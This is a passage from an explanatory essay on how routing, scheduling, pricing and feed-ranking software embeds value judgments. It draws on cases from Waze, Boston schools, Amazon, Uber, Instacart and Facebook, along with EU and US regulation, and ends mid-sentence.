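Traffic researchers call the drivers' own behaviour selfish routing. They measure its inefficiency with the price of anarchy, the total time under selfish routing divided by the lowest possible total. Here it is 20,000/18,750, or about 1.07. *Potential detrimental effects of real-time route recommendations in traffic networks* (2023) cites several studies of this kind that link the widespread use of navigation apps to less efficient traffic.

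Each row of the table is better than the one above by the drivers' measure, but worse for people on the side street. Compared with selfish routing, the planner's solution saves 1,250 minutes, all for the 250 drivers still on the main road, and sends 50% more cars past the houses.

To include the residents, the planner could add a penalty of r minutes for each car on the side street. The total is then lowest with 750 − 25r cars there, for any r between 0 and 30. If r is 10, the best number is 500, which is also what selfish routing produces. If r is 30, the side street should have no through-traffic. Choosing r, like choosing β in the kidney system, is a value judgment, and a planner who leaves the residents out has in effect set r to zero.

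If people also live along the main road, r is the harm a car does on the side street minus the harm it does on the main road. It could be negative if the main road has more homes or a school. Keeping cars off quiet streets protects the people who live there, but it shifts some of the harm to people who already have the most traffic.

### What researchers have measured

*The traffic concentration effects of urban navigation services* (Cornacchia, Nanni and colleagues, 2026) suggests that this second group deserves more attention than it gets. The researchers simulated the morning peak in Florence, Milan and Rome, combining GPS records of trips with routes from services including Google Maps and TomTom. They varied the share of drivers following the app from none to all, and gave the rest an imperfect version of the fastest route.

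When every driver followed a navigation app in heavy traffic, the cars used 4 to 14 per cent fewer roads, depending on the city and the service. Traffic shifted towards highways and main roads, which make up about 6 per cent of the network. These roads' share of carbon dioxide emissions rose from 18 to 36 per cent in Florence, from 10 to 26 per cent in Milan and from 26 to 34 per cent in Rome. Total emissions fell by about a fifth in Milan with some services, but rose by up to 9 per cent in Rome.

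The simulation left out the behaviour that Leonia's residents objected to, which may explain why its results seem to contradict their complaints. Cornacchia and colleagues couldn't include Waze, and they requested routes for future dates, so the services they tested relied on typical traffic and could not react to a jam as it formed. Their findings are better evidence about an ordinary morning than about one with a crash on the motorway.

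The planner's solution doesn't appear in the simulation either. Cornacchia and colleagues assume that apps optimise each request separately, because a company can't make drivers follow its directions. In the example above, a driver sent down the 20-minute side street would see that the main road took 15 minutes and would probably switch.

Traffic counts are no more conclusive. In April 2022 Metz noted that, according to British statistics, traffic had grown by 26 per cent on minor roads in about a decade and by 12 per cent on major roads. Delivery vans could explain only a little of this, and Metz concluded that digital navigation was the most likely main cause. Five months later the Department for Transport's *Minor road traffic estimates review* (2022) cut the minor-road figure for 2009 to 2019 from 26 to 10 per cent. The old figure was too high because the 2019 sample had included more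 busy roads than the 2009 sample. The revised figures showed no growth in London, where the old ones had shown a rise of more than half.

The revision removes most of the evidence for a national shift to minor roads, but a national average could easily hide a few hundred streets that apps have made much busier. News reports help to identify such streets. In *Traffic jam by GPS*, Schade, Savino and colleagues (2024) screened 3,052 articles and found 90 separate stories of harm that journalists attributed to navigation technology, 50 of them from Britain and 29 from the United States. Congestion was the most common complaint, followed by heavy lorries on roads too small for them. Nine articles described accidents.

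Such a collection shows what kinds of harm people report, but not how common those harms are, and it can't prove that an app caused them. Some Los Angeles residents were reporting fake crashes to make Waze divert drivers, but a spokesman for the city's transport department told New Hampshire Public Radio (2016) that no single reason explained the increase in cut-through traffic.

### School buses in Boston and Louisville

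School districts save money by using each bus several times a morning. One bus can bring pupils to a first school for 7:30, a second for 8:30 and a third for 9:30, but only if the schools start at different times, so some children have to start early. In *From School Buses to Start Times*, Bertsimas, Delarue and Martin (2019) describe the choice of times as a conflict between transport costs and other aims. They warn that districts' improvised solutions can be expensive and inequitable, and can damage the health of teenagers who start too early.

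The three researchers, from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), won a competition run by Boston's public schools. Their software first assigned pupils to stops, stops to routes and buses to routes. *Bus Routing Optimization Helps Boston Public Schools Design Better Policies* reports that it cut the fleet by 7 per cent in summer 2017. The 74, an education news site, reports that the software did in 30 minutes what had taken ten employees 3,000 hours. With school start times fixed, routing was close to a technical decision, although a smaller fleet can mean a longer ride or walk for some children.

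Choosing the start times was much more contentious. In December 2017 the Boston School Committee unanimously approved the city's first reform of start times in 30 years, which aimed to let teenagers start later and get younger children home before dark. The district then published a new time for each school. Some primary schools would have started at 7:15, and many parents found they would have to rearrange their jobs and childcare. After loud protests, the district withdrew the new times before the end of the month.

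Bertsimas later told K-12 Dive, "When your kids are affected negatively, it is hard to see the big picture." That may be true of some parents, but others could have understood the whole plan and still objected. A parent who works an early shift might accept that the plan would help teenagers sleep and save the district money, but disagree that these benefits justified the burden on families with younger children. The old schedule also burdened teenagers. Withdrawing the plan left them with early starts that the district had not reconsidered for decades, and they had no similar moment at which to protest.

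Louisville's failure was different. Jefferson County Public Schools, which runs the city's schools, was short of bus drivers and hired the company AlphaRoute to redesign its routes. The district also changed school start times so that fewer drivers could cover the routes. On the first day of term, 9 August 2023, buses ran so late that the last children got home just before ten at night. The district cancelled classes for more than a week while it fixed the plan.

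Nobody in Louisville wanted this outcome or thought efficiency justified it. The plan failed at a goal everyone shared, and better tests of whether drivers could complete the routes on time might have prevented the failure. By the agreed-facts test, this was a technical failure with high stakes. The value-laden decision came afterwards. The district still had too few drivers, so some pupils had to go without a bus, and in April 2024 the school board voted to end transport for most pupils at magnet and traditional schools from the next school year. These schools take children from across the district, and a family without a car might have to give up their child's place. The board made that decision in public, and parents knew whom to blame.

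### Amazon's same-day delivery areas

In April 2016 Bloomberg compared the areas where Amazon offered free same-day delivery with census data on race. In six large American cities, including Atlanta, Chicago and Boston, the service left out, to varying degrees, postcodes where most residents were Black. The clearest example was Boston's Roxbury district, which had no same-day delivery although the neighbourhoods around it did. Roxbury subscribers to Prime, Amazon's membership scheme, paid the same annual fee as subscribers elsewhere.

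Amazon said it didn't consider race. It chose areas by how many Prime members lived there, how far they were from a warehouse, and whether delivery companies could serve them. These are ordinary logistical criteria, and a company launching an expensive service has good reason to start where it has the most customers. But American cities are so segregated that the number of customers in a postcode can act as a proxy for race, even if nobody intends it to. Distance was also a weak explanation for leaving out an area surrounded by others that got the service.

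People who accept all of these facts can disagree about whether Amazon should have accepted a slightly less profitable service area to avoid the pattern. Nobody outside the company could raise the question until journalists mapped the coverage. Amazon extended the service to Roxbury within days, and soon after to the Bronx in New York and the South Side of Chicago. The speed of the change suggests that Amazon could have served these places all along, though public pressure may have made it worth doing so at a loss.

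### Where the EU's draft guidelines would put these systems

In its draft guidelines, the European Commission applies the safety-component test to several road-traffic examples, and adds that a system is high-risk only if a member state has designated its operator as critical. A platform that analyses live data to improve traffic flow falls outside the high-risk tier, as long as it doesn't directly trigger changes in traffic management that could affect safety. The Commission reasons that the platform provides insights and that the traffic system can function without it.

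Software that adjusts traffic lights is high-risk. In one of the Commission's examples, a control system communicates with road users and can give some priority over others. The Commission says this improves the flow on busy roads. It classifies the system as high-risk because a malfunction could cause collisions or gridlock and block ambulances.

The strict duties are reasonable for equipment that could kill someone. But suppose the lights work perfectly and make pedestrians wait 90 seconds so that cars wait 20. As with the tumour software's false alarms, the provider could meet those duties without explaining why it chose that trade-off.

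Bus routes and start times don't seem to match any entry on the list. The list does cover software that assigns pupils to schools, and the Commission includes systems that minimise commuting distance among its examples, because the assignment affects a child's right to education. Software that moves a school's start to 7:15 doesn't assign pupils to schools, but it could affect some families' daily lives just as much.

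The passage closest to deliveries concerns employment. Allocating tasks to workers based on their behaviour or personal traits is high-risk, while assigning work by "geographical proximity to a delivery location" generally isn't. The Commission adds a caveat that neutral criteria must not be a proxy for nationality or ethnicity, which is the kind of problem Bloomberg found. However, the passage protects workers, not customers. Deciding which neighbourhoods to serve appears to be outside the list, so the caveat wouldn't apply, although European law against racial discrimination in services might.

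### Was any of this misclassification?

Boston is a poor example of people mistaking a value-laden decision for a technical one. The researchers wrote openly about competing objectives, a public committee voted on the policy, and parents stopped it. The software arguably made the politics easier, because it let officials see the trade-offs of each combination of aims before they chose one. A risk tier would not have added much to that debate. If anything was missing, it was a chance for parents to see their own schools' likely times before the committee voted.

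The charge is stronger against Amazon, which drew its map privately and had to justify it only after a newspaper investigation. It is also fairly strong against navigation apps, but their makers have a good defence. Roads belong to the public, and local governments can close a street, ban a turn or put in speed bumps. On this view, an app should find the fastest legal route, and elected officials should decide which routes are legal. Waze deferred to local government in this way when it marked Leonia's streets as closed, and Schade and colleagues found that most of the measures local governments took succeeded.

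The defence assumes that local officials can see what the apps are doing and have the power to respond. Leonia spent more than four years in disputes over its ban and lost, partly because it couldn't produce traffic data that supported its case. The navigation companies hold far better data, but Metz found very little public information on how they choose routes or how their choices affect the road network. Metz suggests that governments license navigation providers, as they already license drivers, and require the providers to exchange information with road authorities.

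## When does setting a price stop being a technical matter?

A company that wants to maximise its profit from a product has to estimate how many people would buy it at each price. Two analysts who agree on that aim and on the sales data will usually recommend similar prices, so the calculation is largely technical. But the price also determines who pays how much and who goes without the product.

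Software has made it easier to charge different people different prices. Dynamic pricing follows demand, so everyone who orders a ride in the same place at the same time may see the same high fare. Personalised pricing, which critics call surveillance pricing, depends on what the seller knows or guesses about the customer. Sellers can also vary prices by area, or at random to see how customers react.

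### One program in two markets

Suppose a company sells a product that costs nothing to produce, such as a download, to 100 richer and 100 poorer people. Each richer person would pay up to 10 and each poorer person up to 6. If the company has to charge everyone the same price, it charges 6, which brings in 1,200. At 10, only the richer group would buy, bringing in 1,000. Then the company buys software that estimates what each person would pay and charges exactly that. The richer customers now pay 4 more each, or 400 in total, and the company gains no new customers.

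In another town, the poorer group would pay only 4. A single price of 4 would bring in 800, which is less than the company earns by charging 10, so it charges 10 and the poorer group buys nothing. The same software would charge the richer group 10 and the poorer group 4. That serves 100 more people, and nobody pays more than before.

| What the poorer group would pay | Best single price | Buyers at that price | Revenue | Buyers with personal prices | Revenue with personal prices |
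|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 6 | 200 | 1,200 | 200 | 1,600 |
| 4 | 10 | 100 | 1,000 | 200 | 1,400 |

With two groups of equal size, the company prefers the lower single price whenever the poorer group would pay more than half of what the richer group would, which in this example means more than 5. Personal prices then only take money from customers, but if the poorer group would pay less than 5, they bring in people who would have gone without. The code is identical in both towns, so an inspector can't judge its effects just by reading it and would also need to know what the customers would pay and what the company would otherwise have charged.

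People could know all of that and still disagree about the first town. Some would object to moving 400 from customers to the company's owners, while others wouldn't mind because the money comes from the better-off. The answer might also change if developing the product had cost 1,300. The company would then lose money at a single price of 6 and might never have made the product, but personal prices would cover the cost.

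Personal prices are easier to defend in the second town, but even there the poorer customers don't gain much. Economists measure a buyer's gain as the most they would have paid minus what they do pay, so someone who would pay at most 4 and does pay 4 gains nothing. What people would pay depends on how much money they have as well as how much they want the product.

### The economists' defence

Real companies can only guess what each customer would pay, and some of the wrong guesses leave customers better off. Dubé and Misra (2023), in *Personalized Pricing and Consumer Welfare*, studied this with the recruitment site ZipRecruiter, which charges employers to advertise jobs. They showed new customers randomly chosen prices, used the results to train a model to predict how each kind of customer would respond, and tested the model's prices in a second experiment.

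Dubé and Misra estimated that personalised prices would raise profit by 19 per cent over the best single price. More than 60 per cent of customers would benefit, but customers as a whole would lose, because the minority who faced higher prices would lose more than the majority gained. This is good evidence that personalised pricing doesn't simply raise everyone's price. Choosing between a policy that helps most customers and one that leaves customers with more money in total is still a value judgment. Dubé and Misra found that the change would be an improvement for customers by some measures that give extra weight to equality.

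ZipRecruiter's customers were businesses buying a service they could do without. The results may not apply to a family buying food, or to someone with no other way to get home.

### Prices that follow postcodes

The Princeton Review, an American company that prepares teenagers for university entrance exams, asked website visitors for a postcode before showing them a price for online tutoring. In 2015 a group of Harvard students entered 32,989 postcodes. According to their paper, *Price Discrimination in The Princeton Review's Online SAT Tutoring Service*, the basic package cost $2,760 in about 74 per cent of those postcodes, $3,000 in 18 per cent and $3,240 in the rest.

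Journalists then collected prices themselves and compared them with census figures. ProPublica's *Asians Nearly Twice as Likely to Get Higher Price from Princeton Review* reports that the price of the most expensive package ranged from $6,600 to $8,400. Asian Americans were 1.8 times as likely as other people to live where the company charged one of its higher prices. Income explained only part of the pattern. The company quoted its highest price in one postcode in Flushing, New York, where 70.5 per cent of residents were Asian and the median household income was just $41,884, while residents of some wealthy parts of Dallas saw the lowest price.

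The company said it based prices on its costs and on local competition, and charged the same throughout New York City. Families in Flushing therefore paid the same as families in Manhattan, and the company could have set that price without considering anyone's ethnicity. It also pointed out that its higher prices fell disproportionately on journalists and people who work in finance. But its answer doesn't explain why the whole city should be one price area when incomes differ so much between neighbourhoods. Whoever drew the boundaries of the price areas also decided which poorer families would pay the price set for a rich city.

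The facts about cost were also in dispute. The students argued that the price of online tutoring shouldn't depend on where the customer lives, because the same tutors can teach anyone. The company told ProPublica that some sessions were in person and that tutors typically lived in the same areas as their students. If so, part of the price difference reflected local wages, but an outsider couldn't tell how much.

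Pricing by area can also hurt poorer people more directly. In 2012 the Wall Street Journal found that the office supplier Staples varied its online prices by postcode, apparently charging less to customers who lived near a rival's shop. As a result, people in lower-income areas tended to see higher prices.

Ride-hailing companies set prices for much smaller areas and change them constantly. Chicago required these companies to share their trip data and published it in anonymised form. In *Disparate Impact of Artificial Intelligence Bias in Ridehailing Economy's Price Discrimination Algorithms*, Pandey and Caliskan (2021) combined data on 100 million of these trips with census data. Fares were higher in neighbourhoods with more non-white, poor, young or educated residents. The difference was largest for age, at 0.69 standard deviations, compared with 0.32 for race and 0.28 for poverty.

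These are associations between fares and neighbourhoods, and the researchers had no access to the companies' software. A shortage of nearby drivers could raise fares in a poor district even if the software did not use race. The cause would matter in deciding whether a company had discriminated on purpose, but it would not change what passengers paid.

Christian Haigh, the Harvard student who first noticed the tutoring prices, told ProPublica that such a difference has a very small effect on one person but "can make a big impact to large groups".

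### When customers can't walk away

On 15 December 2014 a gunman took hostages in a café in central Sydney. As people tried to leave the area, demand for rides rose and Uber's software raised fares to as much as four times the normal rate, with a minimum of 100 Australian dollars. Uber first said that higher fares would encourage more drivers to come. After a public outcry, it made rides out of the city centre free and promised refunds to those who had already paid.

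The software did what its designers intended. Uber's surge pricing draws in drivers when cars are scarce and reserves the available cars for the people willing to pay most. On a wet Friday evening that may work well, because someone with a less urgent trip can wait or take the bus. During the siege it gave priority to people with money. Fixed fares would have given priority to whoever opened the app first, which isn't obviously fairer but doesn't depend on income.

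Uber's eventual solution shows that the two functions can be separated. It kept paying drivers the higher rates to bring them into the centre, and paid for the passengers' rides itself. How many drivers a given rate would attract was a factual matter, but who should pay them was a value-laden decision that the software had made by default.

Uber already limited emergency fares elsewhere. In July 2014 it had agreed with New York's attorney general to keep them within the normal range of the previous 60 days, leaving out the three days with the highest prices. During a New York snowstorm six weeks after the siege, it capped fares at 2.8 times the usual rate. A cap makes rides more affordable but may attract fewer drivers, so choosing its level is a value judgment, much like choosing the threshold of a medical test.

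Surge pricing charges more when many people want a car at once, whereas personalised pricing could charge one person more because they are desperate. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, described examples of this in August 2026. According to the law firm Willkie (2026), they include a hotel that raises its rate for someone travelling to a funeral, a food delivery company that charges more if its data suggest the customer can't easily leave home, and a ride-hailing company that charges more if the customer doesn't have a rival's app.

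These cases are hypothetical. In *NYC to bar surveillance pricing as momentum for bans grows nationwide*, Smalley (2026) reports that New York's city council cites a whistleblower who said a major ride-hailing company charged people more when their phone batteries were low. Smalley adds that many people believe grocers, airlines and ride-hailing companies use personalised pricing widely, but that public evidence is limited.

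### Instacart's price tests

The best recent evidence that companies charge people different prices concerns Instacart, an American app for ordering groceries from supermarkets. In September 2025 three organisations tested whether people using the app saw the same prices at the same time: the magazine publisher and testing organisation Consumer Reports, the think tank Groundwork Collaborative and the journalism organisation More Perfect Union. In each of five tests, volunteers put the same 18 to 20 items from one Target or Safeway shop in their baskets and took screenshots. Altogether 437 people took part, and the researchers analysed the 193 complete and correct submissions.

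Groundwork Collaborative's *Same Cart Different Price* (2025) gives the results:

- 74 per cent of the items had more than one price.
- For those items, the highest price was on average 13 per cent above the lowest, and at most 23 per cent.
- The totals for identical baskets differed by about 7 per cent on average. At one Safeway in Seattle they ranged from $114.34 to $123.93.

The researchers found no statistically meaningful links between prices and customers' age, race, sex, income or use of Instacart. This fits the company's explanation that it assigned customers to price groups at random and used no personal data. Instacart said that ten retailers were running short tests, as shops have long done, and that most customers saw the standard price.

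Groundwork Collaborative calculates that the variation could cost a household of four about $1,200 a year, roughly 7 per cent of the $17,424 that Instacart estimates such a household spends on groceries. But a family would lose that much only if it were always in an expensive group while another was always in a cheap one. If Instacart assigned people at random for each test, most of the differences would cancel out over a year. The volunteers were also not a representative sample, which weakens any estimate of how often prices varied more than it weakens the finding that they did.

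Random prices avoid the problem of proxies for race, but customers still didn't know about the experiment. Instacart told retailers on its website that "end shoppers are not aware that they're in an experiment" and described the price changes as negligible. It was also unclear who had made the decision. Instacart said that its retail partners set and controlled their prices, but Target replied that it had no business relationship with the company. Instacart then acknowledged that it copied Target's public prices, added a charge to cover its own costs, and had been testing how large that charge should be.

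The results came out in December 2025, and Instacart ended the tests on December 22. Associated Press' *Instacart ends a program that tested how much shoppers would pay* (2025) describes the tests as a way for retailers to learn what customers would pay. Like Amazon with its delivery map, Instacart changed course only after outsiders had collected the data.

### How the EU's tiers sort prices

The EU's high-risk list includes few prices. Life and health insurance premiums are on it because a bad decision could exclude someone from cover or damage their livelihood. The European Commission's draft guidelines extend the listing to private long-term care insurance and some personal pensions, but not to home or motor insurance.

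That boundary is debatable. Many people live without life insurance, but EU law requires drivers to insure their cars, so a nurse who drives to night shifts can't refuse an expensive policy. The defence is that health and life policies tend to use more sensitive data, and that insurance regulators can deal with the rest. Britain's financial regulator did so in 2022, when it banned insurers from charging existing home and motor customers more than new ones. That rule addressed a value choice directly, since insurers had been charging loyal customers more because they were less likely to switch rather than because they were riskier to insure.

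The high-risk list covers only some of the software used in lending. Software that evaluates whether a person can repay is high-risk, but the European Commission says that entry doesn't cover software used only to set the price of credit, even if it relies on the resulting score. Suppose two borrowers have the same score, and a bank's pricing software sets one borrower's interest rate two percentage points higher because that borrower rarely compares offers. Only the scoring software would be high-risk, even though the pricing software is what treated the borrowers differently. The pricing software would also be high-risk if the bank combined the two in one integrated process.

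Setting ride-hailing drivers' pay by their behaviour is listed as a high-risk employment use. In a footnote to that example, the European Commission says that a system that sets customers' prices falls outside the entry as long as it doesn't influence working conditions such as pay. So a system that raised a stranded passenger's fare would be high-risk under this entry only if it also affected the driver's earnings. No other entry on the closed list seems to cover ordinary consumer prices. Colorado's new AI law covers some personalised prices, but its seven fields don't include groceries or taxi rides.

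### Laws written for prices

Lawmakers have mostly dealt with pricing outside the risk tiers, by requiring companies to disclose personalised prices or by banning them.

Since May 2022, EU consumer law has required online sellers to tell customers when they have used automated decision-making to personalise a price. Sellers don't have to say whether the customer is paying more or less than others. The Commission has been preparing a Digital Fairness Act that could tighten the rules on personalised pricing, and in its work programme it scheduled the proposal for the last quarter of 2026.

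New York State's Algorithmic Pricing Disclosure Act took effect in November 2025, after a federal judge rejected a challenge by retailers. With some exceptions, a company that personalises prices must display the words "THIS PRICE WAS SET BY AN ALGORITHM USING YOUR PERSONAL DATA." Groundwork Collaborative objects that the notice omits which data the company used and whether using them raised the price, and that it isn't clear what a customer could do about it.

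The FTC wants a fuller notice. Its proposed policy statement of 19 August 2026 would have companies disclose the basis for personalising a price and the types of data used, if customers would reasonably expect everyone to pay the same (Baker McKenzie's *FTC proposes enforcement framework for personalized pricing* (2026)). The agency concedes that Congress has not given it the power to ban personalised pricing altogether, according to InfoLawGroup's *The Price Is Right, Just Not the Same for Everyone*. Public comments closed in September, and the statement remains a proposal.

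The FTC also needs better evidence. In 2024 it ordered eight companies that sell or advertise pricing tools, including Mastercard and JPMorgan Chase, to explain them. Andrew Ferguson, then a commissioner and now the chair, said that charging people different prices based on personal data was "ancient and commonplace" in industries such as insurance and credit, according to Frankfurt Kurnit's *FTC Announces Inquiry into Surveillance Pricing*. On 28 October 2026 the FTC sent new orders to nine companies, including Uber, Instacart, Walmart and Delta Air Lines. They have 45 days to describe how they set prices and, in some cases, workers' pay. James (2026), in *Full list of companies FTC probing over "personalized pricing"*, stresses that the orders are part of a study and do not mean the FTC has found that anyone broke the law.

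Several states and cities have gone further than disclosure. New Jersey's Fair Price Protection Act, passed in July 2026, bans grocery prices based on personal data, including data from cameras and sensors in shops (MediaPost, *New Jersey Bans 'Surveillance Pricing' For Groceries*, 2026). The state also froze the introduction of new electronic shelf labels for a year (PYMNTS, *New Jersey Bans Surveillance Pricing and Freezes Digital Shelf Labels*, 2026). Smalley reports that Connecticut and Maryland have similar bans, that Seattle's became law in October, and that New York's city council approved one by 44 votes to 5 on 12 November. New York's state legislature passed a ban in June, but the governor had not signed it by mid-November.

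These bans target the use of personal data, which is only one way to charge people different prices. They would probably not have applied to Instacart's tests if the company really did assign customers at random, or to the surge in Sydney, where the software responded to demand in an area.

A strict ban would also treat the two imaginary towns alike. It would save the richer customers 400 in the first and keep 100 poorer people from buying the product in the second. New York City's bill allows genuine and transparent discounts, such as those for students and veterans, so a seller could still offer a lower price to some groups that might otherwise go without. But the seller in the first town could use the same exemption by raising its advertised price from 6 to 10 and offering a discount of 4 to groups that tend to be poorer. The richer customers would again pay 400 more.

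## How did ranking posts turn out to shape politics and wellbeing?

Facebook is free to use and earns nearly all its revenue by selling users' attention to advertisers. Each user has far more posts available than they have time to read, so the order of the posts largely determines who gets that attention. Early social media sites used chronological feeds, which show posts from the accounts a person follows, newest first. Most large platforms now rank posts by how they expect each user to react. This looks like a prediction problem, and much of the work is prediction.

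### How a ranking formula works

Ranking usually takes two steps. A model first estimates how likely the user is to react to a post in each of several ways, such as liking it or commenting on it. The software then multiplies each estimate by a weight and adds up the results:

score = (w₁ × p₁) + (w₂ × p₂) + …

Each p is the predicted chance of one kind of reaction, and each w is the value the company gives that reaction. The post with the highest score goes to the top. In early 2023 Twitter's formula used ten kinds of reaction, including lingering on a tweet for at least two minutes (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023, *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*). Facebook's software could draw on more than 10,000 signals and recalculated the scores each time a user refreshed the feed (Merrill and Oremus, Washington Post, 2021, *Five points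 for anger, one for a ‘like’*).

Predicting reactions is a technical task because engineers can check the predictions against what users do. Choosing how much weight to give each reaction also takes a value judgment, because no record of clicks and comments can show how many likes a comment is worth. A company could find by experiment which weights keep people on its site longest, but deciding to care only about that would itself be a value judgment.

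Suppose the software predicts that post P will get 100 likes, and that post Q will get 20 likes and 20 angry reactions. A like is worth one point. The table shows each post's score under the weights Facebook gave the angry reaction at different times and, for comparison, under a weight equal to that of a like.

| Weight of an angry reaction | When Facebook used it | Score of P | Score of Q | Which goes first |
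|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | From 2017 | 100 | 120 | Q |
| 4 | From 2018 | 100 | 100 | Tie |
| 1.5 | During 2020 | 100 | 50 | P |
| 1 | Never (equal to a like) | 100 | 40 | P |
| 0 | From September 2020 | 100 | 20 | P |

The posts, the readers and the predictions are the same in every row. Changing one number changes which post people see first.

### The weights Facebook chose

Much of what outsiders know about these weights comes from internal documents that Frances Haugen, a former Facebook employee, leaked in 2021. The documents show that in 2017, when people were posting and talking to each other less, Facebook made each of its five new emoji reactions ("love", "haha", "wow", "sad" and "angry") worth five likes. The theory was that choosing an emoji took more effort than clicking "like" and so showed a stronger feeling.

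Techdirt's *Let Me Rewrite That For You* reasonably objects to describing this as a bonus for anger, because all five reactions had the same weight. A 2020 document counted 11 billion "love" reactions a week and 429 million angry ones, so posts that people loved got most of the benefit. But the uniform weight still gave a large boost to posts that made people angry. One employee warned early on that favouring "controversial" posts could let in more spam and abuse.

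In January 2018 Facebook's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, announced a much larger change. The company would now rank posts to encourage "meaningful social interactions", mainly between friends and family. *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place* (Hagey and Horwitz, 2021) describes the internal point system. A like was worth one point, an emoji reaction or a reshare without text was worth five, and a significant comment or reshare was worth 30. Multipliers adjusted the points according to whether the people involved were friends, members of the same group or strangers. Before these adjustments, a post with four long comments scored higher than a post with 100 likes, even if all four were insults.

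Zuckerberg said the aim was to improve users' wellbeing, because research suggested that passively watching videos was worse for them than talking to people they knew. He expected time on the site to fall, and it did. The documents also give a commercial reason, the fear that people who had stopped commenting would eventually leave. The change slowed the decline in comments and mostly increased the number of people using Facebook each day. Facebook used comments and reshares as a proxy for its goal of "meaningful interaction".

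Within months, Facebook's staff had evidence that the proxy was poor. In surveys in the summer of 2018, many users said their feeds had got worse. That autumn, the head of the online publisher BuzzFeed complained that its most divisive posts were spreading furthest. He cited one about white people that had drawn 16,000 comments, many of them arguing about race. Nieman Lab (2021) reported that an outside analysis in 2019 found the change had pushed up articles on topics such as abortion, religion and guns. In an internal report the same year, Facebook researchers wrote that the new ranking had led a Polish political party to increase the share of its posts that were negative from half to 80 per cent.

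The complaints from publishers and parties are good evidence that people who post for a living changed what they wrote to suit the formula. They don't prove that the ranking made politics angrier overall. Publishers and parties had reasons to blame Facebook for their own choices, and a company spokesman pointed out that some American partisan divisions had been growing for decades before Facebook existed.

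Facebook took more than two years to change the relevant weights. In spring 2020 it removed the boost that civic and health posts got for being likely to spread through long chains of reshares. Staff wanted to remove it for other topics too, but Zuckerberg did not want to if that would reduce engagement. In 2019, staff had also proposed making an angry reaction worth one like or nothing while keeping "love" at four. Managers dropped the plan at the last minute, and an employee later wrote that "the voice of caution won out". Treating every emotion alike presumably seemed neutral, but it meant still counting an angry reaction as four likes.

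In 2020, after more research showed that users disliked getting angry reactions to their posts, Facebook cut the weight of each reaction to 1.5 likes. That September it reduced "angry" to zero and raised "love" and "sad" to two likes.

Some of the problems that Facebook staff found were ordinary faults. The software could halve the score of a post it identified as harmful, which was usually enough to push the post far down the feed. But an average post scored a few hundred while a few scored as much as a billion, and those stayed at the top even after their scores were halved, which nobody at Facebook would have defended. The weight given to anger depended on values, and staff could have agreed on every figure in the company's research and still wanted different weights. One employee called anger a "core human emotion", and another argued that posts that make people angry might be essential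 to protests against corrupt regimes.

After the change to zero, Facebook's data scientists found that users saw less misinformation and graphic violence and were just as active. Merrill and Oremus conclude that there had been no trade-off. That seems right for the company, which lost nothing it was measuring, but it may not be right for a protest movement whose posts reached fewer people, because total activity on the site would not show that loss.

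### What ranking does to the posts people see

When Twitter introduced ranking in 2016, it left a random 1 per cent of users on the chronological feed. Huszár, Hardt and colleagues (2021), in *Algorithmic Amplification of Politics on Twitter*, used this group, which included nearly two million daily users, to measure how ranking affected politicians. Their measure was:

amplification = (share of ranked users who saw the tweets ÷ share of chronological users who saw them) − 1

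The researchers studied 3,634 legislators' accounts in seven countries between April and August 2020. If 10 per cent of users with chronological feeds and 15 per cent of users with ranked feeds saw a party's tweets, the amplification was 50 per cent. In six of the countries, ranking amplified the largest mainstream party of the right more than its counterpart on the left. The gap was widest in Canada, where ranking amplified the Conservatives by 167 per cent and the Liberals by 43 per cent. In Germany the difference was not statistically significant. Far-left and far-right parties generally got less amplification than moderate ones.

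Individual politicians on the right did no better than those on the left. This is compatible with the result for parties, because a party's audience also depends on how much its politicians' audiences overlap. For example, two politicians might reach the same 10 people on chronological feeds and 20 each on ranked feeds. Their party's audience doubles if they reach the same 20, but quadruples if they each reach a different 20. Huszár and colleagues did not establish why the parties differed, and nothing suggests that anyone at Twitter intended it. Their figures probably understate the effect, because users with chronological feeds still saw tweets that people with ranked feeds had shared.

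In February 2023, Milli and colleagues collected the first ten tweets from the ranked feeds of 806 American users and the ten newest tweets from accounts those users followed. They then asked the users about each tweet without saying which feed it came from. The ranked tweets expressed more anger, by 0.47 standard deviations, and more hostility towards the other political side, by 0.24. Users liked the ranked tweets slightly more overall but liked the political ones less.

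The researchers then built a third feed from the tweets that users said they wanted to see. It contained less anger and less partisan content, mainly because it dropped tweets from the reader's opponents. Hostility towards those opponents stayed about the same. A company that ranked posts by users' stated wishes instead of their clicks might therefore make its feed more pleasant but also more one-sided, and users could reasonably disagree about whether that was an improvement. However, the third feed drew on only about 20 tweets per person, and a platform with millions to choose from might find polite tweets from opponents that people were happy to read.

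Audit results differ. *Lower Quantity, Higher Quality* (2024) followed 243 Twitter users for three weeks and found that ranking reduced the amount of news they saw but may have made that news more politically moderate. It covered only news, while Milli and colleagues covered every kind of tweet, so both results could be right.

### What ranking does to people's opinions

Showing people angrier posts doesn't necessarily change what they think. In the largest test, academics worked with Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, during the 2020 US election. In *How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior*, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) moved a random sample of consenting users on both platforms to chronological feeds. These users spent much less time on the platforms and saw less uncivil content on Facebook, but they saw more political and untrustworthy content on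 both. Their political attitudes and polarisation did not measurably change. Related experiments reduced reshared posts and posts from like-minded sources, and Niskanen Center's *Are claims that social media polarizes us overblown* reports that they found no measurable change either. The reshare result is striking because Facebook's own staff had blamed reshares for much of the trouble.

In *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (2024, published in *Science* in 2025), Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues changed how much people saw of one kind of post instead of changing the whole ranking. They recruited 1,256 American users of X (formerly Twitter) in the summer of 2024. A browser extension sent each person's feed to a language model, which flagged political posts expressing at least four of eight attitudes, such as partisan animosity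 or support for undemocratic practices. For a week, the software moved these posts down some people's feeds and added more of them to others'.

Participants rated their feelings towards the other party from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). Those who saw fewer hostile posts became 2.1 degrees warmer, and those who saw more became 2.5 degrees colder. The researchers compare each shift to at least three years of change in American society. But the estimates are imprecise, and the first shift could plausibly be anywhere from 0.2 to 4.1 degrees. The researchers found no significant change in how much people used X, so a company might be able to rank posts this way at little cost.

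Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X’s feed algorithm*, ran the experiment in both directions. In summer 2023 they randomly assigned 4,965 American users to X's ranked feed or its chronological one for about seven weeks. Among people who had been using the chronological feed, those who switched to the ranked one:

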